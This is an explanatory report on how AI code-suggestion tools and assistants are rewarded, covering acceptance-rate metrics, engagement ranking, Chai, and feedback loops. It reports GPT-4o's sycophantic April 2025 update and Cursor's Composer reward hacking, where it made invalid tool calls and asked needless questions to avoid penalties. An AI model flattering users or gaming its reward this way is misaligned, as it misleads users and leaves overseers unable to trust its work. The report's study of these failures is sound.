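For code suggestions, the utilities can be amounts of time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the expected time a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Let V be the time to check the suggestion, E the time to edit it after accepting it, and W the time to write the code by hand. If the programmer isn't kept waiting for the suggestion, showing it takes

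V + pE + (1 − p)W

and not showing it takes W. Showing it saves time when

p > V / (W − E)

Suppose a suggestion takes 4 seconds to check and 10 to edit, and the code would take 30 seconds to write. The threshold is 4/(30 − 10), or 20%. Now suppose the suggestion is a single word that takes 1 second to check, needs no editing and would take 2 seconds to write. The threshold is 1/(2 − 0), or 50%. A fixed threshold is therefore an approximation, even for one programmer.

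These times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time, based on Copilot logs, explained only 13% of the variation, so they used the probability of acceptance instead, which they could estimate better. But acceptance also depends on things the logs do not record. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%.

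Such models partly learn which people tend to accept suggestions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Their model predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The most important inputs were the version of the editing software, which corresponded to the version of the AI model, and the programmer's recent acceptance rate. A filter built on these inputs might mostly hide suggestions from particular people instead of at particular moments.

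Someone can also need help and still turn it down. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate the two probabilities separately and offer help only if

p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed opportunity. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 25% for someone who certainly needs help and about 63% for someone with a 20% chance of needing it. In a test on recorded activity, 52% of offers from GPT-4o, an older general model, were false alarms, compared with 23% from the PRISM model. A panel of language models decided which offers counted as false alarms, and it agreed with human volunteers 89% of the time. However, in a version of the test that used only thresholds, a fixed threshold of 0.5 beat the adaptive one, because the estimates of need were poorly calibrated.

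### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model not to show a suggestion that the programmer would probably reject.

GitHub Copilot used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. In 2022, an outside programmer found that the filter calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor later used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise its average reward, to teach the model that writes the suggestions when not to make one.

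Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises it shows a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. One acceptance makes up for three rejections. This is Horvitz's rule with a penalty of 0.25 for interrupting and 0.75 for failing to help, except that it uses whether the user accepts the suggestion in place of what the user wants. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

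The training method is called policy gradient. As in LongNAP's training, a choice becomes more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. In the simplest case, the model shows a suggestion in a given situation with probability q, and a single adjustable number controls q. The average push on that number is proportional to

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

The last factor sets the direction of the push. The first two make learning slow when the model almost never shows a prediction in that situation. With q at 0.01, the push is about 25 times weaker than with q at 0.5. The reward for staying silent is 0 whether or not the user would have accepted the prediction, so a model that has wrongly learned to stay silent gets little evidence of its mistake.

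The calculation also requires on-policy data, meaning records from the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their responses for the next update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Most companies that train language models release a new one every few months. Cursor's schedule is closer to that of the Kuaishou recommender that trains continuously on its live-stream log.

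The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

### GitHub's next edit suggestions

GitHub launched next edit suggestions for Copilot in February 2025. For its first training data, the company used its own pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (November 2025), GitHub reports that the resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model. It avoided unfinished code and the line the user was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

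A pull request shows the final code, but not the order of the edits or the attempts that the programmer abandoned. For the worker's morning, the equivalent would be a list of every document that had changed by noon, with no times. Pull requests also contain almost no examples where the code should be left alone, because they record only changes. Even so, GitHub's model was too cautious, probably because finished code contains few of the half-written lines that appear in a live editor.

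GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and trained a model on them. A small set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less selective one. After users complained of too many suggestions, GitHub added more "no-edit" samples, in which the correct output is no change. Other developers also treat showing nothing as an answer that can be right or wrong. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) explains that next-edit models can return an empty edit, which the editor does not display. In *NES* (2025), which describes another next-edit system, half of the test cases check whether the model avoids sending the programmer to a new location needlessly.

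Recorded sessions provide examples of good edits but don't explicitly show what makes an edit bad. To teach a model this, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggestion against written criteria. The criteria cover correctness and how easy the change is to read on screen, and GitHub revises them when it finds new kinds of unhelpful edits. The grader can score suggestions for code with no recorded next edit, so GitHub could train on much more data. Unlike Cursor, which bases the reward on users' responses, GitHub bases it on the grader's scores and measures user behaviour later, when it tests candidate models on a small share of live requests.

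GitHub released three major updates to Copilot's code suggestions in 2025. The April version made more suggestions, the May version made fewer after users complained, and the November version made fewer still. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer before one was good enough to replace the May model. Some users had asked for fewer suggestions and others for more, and the company concluded that no single setting suits everyone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub has since combined its separate models into one.

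### What a higher acceptance rate means

A rise of 28% in the acceptance rate sounds like a large gain in useful suggestions, but the rate also rises when the system simply shows fewer poor ones. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, separate the two effects by counting opportunities, the moments at which the editor could reasonably make a suggestion:

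accepted per opportunity = shown per opportunity × accepted per shown

For Cursor, this gives 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011, or about 1% more accepted suggestions. The same calculation for GitHub's releases gives:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
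| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The calculation assumes all the percentages are relative changes, so a 28% rise takes a rate of 25% to 32%, not to 53%. It also assumes the old and new models had equal opportunities to make suggestions. Cursor reports its figures as whole numbers, so from rounding alone the true change could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.2%.

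Only the April release clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions. The others mostly removed suggestions that users did not accept. Suppose the model before GitHub's November release showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. The new model would show 75.5 and users would accept 23.9, which is about one fewer accepted suggestion and 23 fewer unaccepted ones. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, where one acceptance offsets three rejections, this is a clear improvement. It would be a loss only if an unaccepted suggestion did the user almost no harm.

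A filter can also raise the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that people would have used. Mozannar and colleagues calculated that they could hide 52.9% of Copilot's suggestions in their test data, of which 91.3% had been rejected. Users had accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. Hiding 52.9 would have removed 4.6 of those, leaving 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 shown. The acceptance rate would rise to 38%, while users would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. (The paper gives 45.6%, which it expects to be an overestimate.)

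The number of acceptances also doesn't reflect how much each one contributes. Suppose a model writes ten lines and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. All ten will be right only 35% of the time, so the model can get a much higher acceptance rate by offering one line at a time. Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias toward short suggestions by using an acceptance model to score pieces of different lengths from correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the first line was already in place, a very short piece often scored highest, and for at least 40 problems that piece was just the first token.

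GitHub had the same problem with its ordinary code completions. *The road to better completions* (October 2025) says that focusing on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. By contrast, in a production test reported in *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a new edit model had about the same acceptance rate as the old one, but users accepted 9.6% more lines of code.

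### Whether acceptance tracks time saved

The main evidence for the acceptance rate is that it predicts how productive programmers feel. Ziegler and colleagues matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to their usage data. The acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than any other measure they tried, including whether accepted code stayed in the file. But the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity between users.

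*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how long 243 people, mostly students, took to solve short programming tasks with different models or with no AI. People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |

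CodeLlama-34b had the lowest acceptance rate, yet people using it finished faster on average than people using CodeLlama-7b. An operator that chose between those two by acceptance rate would have picked the model whose users took longer. This result is only suggestive, because neither CodeLlama-34b's time saving nor the difference in acceptance between the two models was statistically significant, and the times combine people who used autocomplete with people who used a chat version of the same model. Accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed unchanged over the next minute more often than accepted code from CodeLlama-7b, so persistence matched the time savings better than acceptance did.

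A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a time saving either. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), those using Cursor accepted just under 44% of what the AI generated, about twice the rate in the Copilot logs above, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers spent time checking code that they then rejected, and all of them reported having to edit AI-generated code. The acceptance rate leaves out this checking and editing time, which the threshold formula includes.

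The estimate of that slowdown is uncertain and out of date. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the result with a method suited to such a small group and found that it could be consistent with no effect. In a later experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers avoided the study or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Other trials have found clear gains. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a GitHub experiment in which programmers finished one task 55% faster, and a larger field experiment in three organisations that found about half that effect. These trials all compare working with AI to working without it, so they do not show whether a higher or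 lower threshold for showing suggestions would save more time.

Saving time may not be the right goal either. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to suggest the rest of a word. At each character, their system could show a suggestion or wait, and its reward was the typing time saved minus the time spent reading suggestions. In simulations, the best learned policy averaged a reward of 9.37, against 9.27 for a fixed threshold of 30%, a difference within the margin of error.

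Chitnis and colleagues measured how much reading a suggestion slows typing by having nine people type assigned sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. They assumed that writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, a figure from a different input method. On these figures, suggesting the rest of a word with four letters left saves time on average if the suggestion has more than about a 2% chance of being right. In their simulations, the best policy was to show the top suggestion every time. Typing on a keyboard is faster, which would raise the threshold somewhat, and a multi-line code edit takes far longer to check than a word. But as the researchers note, people do not like suggestions that are always on, and earlier research found that people often like having suggestions even when these slow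 them down.

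## Choosing what the model is rewarded for

Cursor trains Tab to make suggestions that users accept, while other developers train their autocomplete systems to save typing time. If developers choose the wrong reward for autocomplete, each poor suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The choice matters more for an assistant that suggests how to spend a morning, because people often accept things they later regret.

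### Four possible targets

Suppose the assistant can show the worker one card after the calendar. The worker accepts a news card on 70% of mornings and a report card on 55%. Looking back at the end of the week, the worker thinks the time on the report was well spent and the time on the news site was worth nothing. If the worker always opens one or the other, twenty mornings go like this:

| Card shown | Opens the news site | Opens the report | Cards accepted |
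|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | – |
| news | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| report | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Developers could train the model on what the worker will do, what the worker will accept, what keeps the worker using the assistant, or what the worker endorses on reflection.

A reward for forecasting what the worker would do unassisted favours neither card, because the worker opens each item on half of mornings. If the developers score the forecast while the card is on screen, the reward favours the news card, because showing it makes the forecast come true more often. A reward for acceptance also favours the news card, by 14 mornings to 11. A reward for what the worker endorses on reflection favours the report card, by 11 mornings to 6.

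The table doesn't show which card would keep the worker using the assistant. The news card probably produces more minutes of use in the first week, but a worker who keeps missing deadlines might turn the assistant off in the second month.

By the worker's later judgement, the news card is also worse than no card. It cuts the number of report mornings from ten to six, while the report card adds only one. The worker accepts the news card more often than the report card, so the acceptance rate does not reveal this harm.

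LongNAP's reward depends only on how well its predictions match what the person did. SleepWalk, the demonstration agent, acts on those predictions. If someone keeps putting off a report to read the news, more accurate predictions would make SleepWalk better at opening the news site for them. Shaikh and colleagues treat their case of the habitual procrastinator as an alignment problem. They compare it to filter bubbles, where a social media feed narrows to what a person already likes, and to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. As a possible remedy, they suggest adapting methods that steer social media feeds using people's answers to questions about their values.

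The forecast could still help a procrastinator. If the assistant predicts at 9:11 that the worker is about to open the news site, a policy with a different reward could show the report card then.

Reflection isn't a perfect standard either. The worker might call the news worthless because that sounds respectable or because a deadline is close, and might answer differently in a calmer week. But the worker's reflection still contains information that the log lacks.

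### How engagement can rise while users lose

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this kind of problem can arise even when a company's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

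Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts only system 2's benefit as the user's utility. Four numbers matter:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without really deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
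- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.

The expected results of a visit are

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the terms with p cover the items that follow once system 2 would rather have left. Each of these later items lowers utility by W and adds no benefit. If the expected utility is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

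With W = 1 and v = 1.4, the model gives:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 2 |
| more moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 1 |
| more moreish still | 2/3 | 4/5 | 7 | 0 |
| slightly beyond that | 0.7 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |
| interesting for longer | 0 | 6/7 | 7 | 2.8 |

If visits grow from five items to seven, the company can't tell from that alone whether the user's utility has risen to 2.8 or fallen to zero. If the company keeps making its content more moreish, engagement climbs steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who use a service heavily and then go "cold turkey".

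Moreish content can raise utility in this model. Suppose that more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.4 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to 0 at a p of about 0.84. Visits keep getting longer, from 5 items when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.84. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only over the first part of that range, and nobody can tell from the length of visits where utility starts to fall.

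This is a theoretical result, so it doesn't show how often real services are on the harmful side. It also assumes that the patient self's preferences are the real ones. For an assistant, something like moreishness might come from ending every answer with an offer to do one more small thing. People might keep saying yes for the same reason they keep eating chips, or because the offers are good.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

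*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed built on engagement showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The ranking predicted actions such as replying and retweeting. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

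The figures below are differences between the engagement ranking and the newest-first list, in standard deviations (a unit based on how much the answers normally vary).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
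| wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Time spent on a service seems to be a poor measure of what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. However, the participants preferred the ranked tweets only very slightly overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones.

Engagement was somewhat useful as a sign of what people wanted, since the ranking did a little better than no ranking. It failed for one kind of content, which people reacted to strongly but would rather not have seen. Developers who looked only at the average preference would have missed this failure.

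Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, by picking the ten tweets that each person rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, largely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as the engagement feed did. A reward based on what people say they want can therefore have side effects too. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, the study covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

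### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms have good reason to rank by engagement. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a more chronological feed, and over three months those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected this and other evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with 18 participants, most from seven large platforms. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but that adding other signals can retain even more users.

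One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. When YouTube ranked videos it considered trashy lower, people were watching 0.5% less at three weeks. By three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment, removing several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active.

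Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A test that short at YouTube would probably have favoured keeping the trashy videos. An assistant's developers could make the same mistake with the worker's news card if they compared only the first two weeks of use.

These results also suggest that, over longer periods, what keeps people using a product conflicts less with what they endorse on reflection. But retention still measures use, and people can keep returning to something they regret.

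Platforms can also ask people directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already surveying users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. YouTube surveys a small sample of viewers and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Choosing people and items at random avoids the bias in click data, where a small share of users often produces most of the clicks.

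But the predictions are weak. One platform reported that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even direct surveys often can't detect whether a change makes people better off. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to measure.

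Feeds usually rank items by a weighted sum of several predictions, and an assistant could do the same. Let w be the weight on acceptance and 1 − w the weight on the worker's later verdict, with a verdict of 1 for opening the report from the card and 0 for opening the news. The expected rewards are

news card: 0.70w + 0(1 − w) = 0.70w

report card: 0.55w + 0.55(1 − w) = 0.55

The news card wins only if w is above 0.55/0.70, or about 79%. So if the developers knew the worker's verdicts, they could fix the problem by giving those verdicts a little over a fifth of the weight.

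A weak survey model makes this much harder because its estimates would be closer together, perhaps 0.30 for the report card and 0.25 for the news card. The news card would then win whenever w was above 25%. For the report card to win, the developers would have to put more than three-quarters of the weight on the survey model's prediction, which they have little reason to trust.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

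The clearest early example of rewarding a chatbot for engagement is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model, a separate network that scores possible replies.

The simplest labels came from the log: a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message after it. Irvine and colleagues also tried labels based on whether users asked for a different reply, and on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. In their first experiments, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

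In live tests, this method increased the average length of conversations by up to 70% and the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The gains were still growing when the reward model had trained on 24 million examples. Chai did not change the chatbot's own weights in this experiment, so the reward affected only which candidate replies people saw. Irvine and colleagues proposed, as future work, retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations, which would have made a full feedback loop.

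Irvine and colleagues argue that the purpose of a social chatbot is to entertain, and that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it. That is a reasonable defence of the labels for an entertainment app, but they would work badly for an assistant because they count the final reply in every conversation as a failure. If the worker asks for a summary table, gets a good one and goes back to the report, the reply that solved the problem is labelled 0. A reply with a mistake is labelled 1, because the worker has to write again to have it corrected.

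Longer conversations don't always come with more return visits, either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed the use of Zo, an earlier social chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations started fewer of them, and the 10% who started the most conversations had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and both measures rose in Chai's randomised tests. But it means that "engagement" covers more than one target, and a company that wants people to return could be making a mistake by rewarding long conversations.

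### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company had trained and tested the update.

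OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

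OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' immediate approval therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. If people tend to rate flattery highly, a model trained to flatter will also do well in these A/B tests, so the tests will not reveal the mistake. The expert testers were a more independent check because they were not judging whether an answer pleased them personally.

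A thumbs-up falls between acceptance and reflective endorsement. The user has stopped to give an opinion, which is more than a click, but does so moments after reading the answer. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may rate the answer highly that evening and very differently a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

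The episode is good evidence that a reward based on users' approval can make an assistant worse, and in simulations such training has produced manipulation. It is weaker evidence about engagement. OpenAI's list of rewards, which may be incomplete, does not include time spent or return visits. The company also does not report how much more people liked the agreeable model or whether they came back more often. People might enjoy being agreed with but use such an assistant less once they stop trusting it.

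### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor trained Tab on accepted and rejected edits, and has since applied the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions. It can then release the new version, as often as every five hours.

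The main reason to train on real users is that they are hard to simulate. A company can build a realistic copy of a programmer's computer for an agent to practise on, but a simulated programmer will react differently from a real one.

In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These are better measures than acceptance alone, because an edit that survives has usually passed some later check. But they don't fully measure whether programmers would endorse the edits on reflection. Code can stay in a project because nobody has looked at it again, and a programmer can be satisfied with an edit that contains a hidden bug.

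Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing the job better. In one, Composer sometimes produced an invalid tool call, which is a badly formed instruction to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded these examples from training, and discarding an example has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that the model has a 30% chance of completing, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

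0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Cursor's Composer model learned to make invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail, because an invalid call earned a reward of 0 and a failure earned less. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a model that asked the user a question instead of editing could not lose points for bad code. Composer began putting off risky edits by asking questions. Asking is right when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

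Cursor Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but in its case that is intentional. An agent with an explicit instruction has much less reason to do nothing, so getting zero reward for doing nothing let it avoid difficult work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because real people who need something done will not tolerate it. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This argument is fairly strong for failures that annoy people, such as invalid tool calls and needless questions, but much weaker for sycophancy. GPT-4o's users did not complain about sycophancy in the A/B test, because many of them seemed to like it.

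As agents take on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, perhaps once every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be more informative because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. For the same reason, it would probably be closer to what users endorse on reflection.

### Subscriptions, running costs and advertising

A company funded by advertising generally earns more when people spend longer in its app. A company that charges a fixed monthly fee earns the same from a light user as from a heavy one, but pays more to run the model for the heavy one. A subscription therefore gives the company a reason to keep people subscribed for years, but not to increase the time they spend chatting.

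Running costs matter for the new proactive assistants. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI first offered Dots only on its expensive Pro plan, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter they were compute-intensive. When OpenAI added Dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December 2026, it credited efficiency improvements. Claude Duet, including its background checks, shares a usage limit with the subscriber's ordinary Claude chats. According to Shao, Anthropic has Duet check connected accounts only every few hours because continual checks would use up the limit much faster.

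OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes the subscription argument that people will want to keep paying for ChatGPT if it helps them. The company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people finish what they came to do. It adds that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. On the day it published the post, OpenAI began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

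But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People can return because it is useful, out of habit, or because they have become dependent on it, and counting visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways a company can use a measure like this: as a goal for the whole company, as a goal for a team, in tests that decide whether to launch a feature, and as a term in the formula that ranks items. OpenAI has said that it tracks return visits and that its A/B tests examine patterns of use, among other things. It has not said that return visits are part of the reward in training. Launch decisions can also push a product towards engagement. If a company trains ten candidate models and always releases the one that people use most, its users will get more engaging models over time, even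 if no model was trained on engagement.

Advertising and shopping change the incentives because the income depends more on the decisions an assistant influences than on the minutes people spend with it. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* argues that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy or where to go, and that relevant, useful and clearly labelled offers have real value when someone is close to a decision. In OpenAI's example of the cheaper television, the dot gets the user a $300 refund. A company paid by commission on sales would earn nothing from that refund.

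Meta's Muse has no advertising, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that most people should be able to use the free version, while subscriptions from heavy users help to cover computing costs. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter used it on any given day. Meta therefore measures daily use and presents it as a success, but that does not show that Meta trains Muse on it.

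### What the companies may do with the logs

Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI confirms in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. James (2026) covers the opt-outs for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

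For the three proactive assistants, the payment terms and data settings are as follows:

| | Muse | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people pay | free, or $20 or $100 a month | within ChatGPT Plus, Pro and several workplace plans | within a paid Claude plan during the preview; later price undisclosed |
| Training on conversations | Meta may use queries by default; users can opt out | ChatGPT's general setting for individuals allows it by default; users can opt out | Claude's general settings include an opt-out |

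The entries for Dots and Duet describe the general settings of ChatGPT and Claude, which may not cover everything an always-on agent records. Muse has the most specific terms of the three. Axios reports that Meta is working on a confidential version that would keep the company from seeing what happens in the user's workspace. Meta's commitment not to share conversations with its advertising systems applies to Muse, but not to everything people type into its other AI products.

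OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with the user's ChatGPT memory, learns how the user likes to work and accepts feedback. A dot could do all of this with stored notes, without any training.

A company with permission to train on the worker's log could use it as text for the model to imitate, as a source of thumbs ratings, or as a record of which cards the worker tapped. Each use would produce a different assistant. Cursor has outlined how it turns users' responses into its agent's reward. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have disclosed whether accepting a suggestion from Muse, a dot or Duet, or returning the next day, counts towards any reward.

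## Learning from logs that the system has influenced

A company that trains its assistant on the cards a worker tapped is training partly on the effects of its own cards. Recommender researchers have studied this feedback loop for years, mostly in simulations. Research on assistants has covered parts of the loop, but nobody appears to have studied all of it in an assistant that people use.

### How one card changes the log

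Left alone, the worker splits mornings evenly between the news site and the report. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The forecast is tied, and the assistant happens to show the news card.
2. The card raises the worker's news visits from 10 to 14 in 20 mornings.
3. A log without the cards records the extra visits as if they were unprompted.
4. Retraining raises the forecast for the news to 70%, and the assistant keeps showing the news card.

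A forecast that fits the log and a rule that shows the likeliest item are enough to lead the worker to read more news. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it and the reward covers nothing beyond the next morning.

The loop also makes the model look better. A model that always predicts that the worker will open the news site is right on 50% of mornings before the assistant starts showing cards and on 70% afterwards. A developer comparing these scores might report a gain of 20 percentage points, although the model has learned nothing new about the worker. A holdout group of randomly chosen mornings without cards would reveal the mistake, because the worker still opens the news site on half of them.

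The first card was an accident, and it could have been the card for the report. In that case, the worker would have opened the report on 11 of 20 mornings. Retraining would then have set the predicted chance of opening it at 55%, and the assistant would have kept showing that card. With either first card, the log would seem to confirm the choice that produced it.

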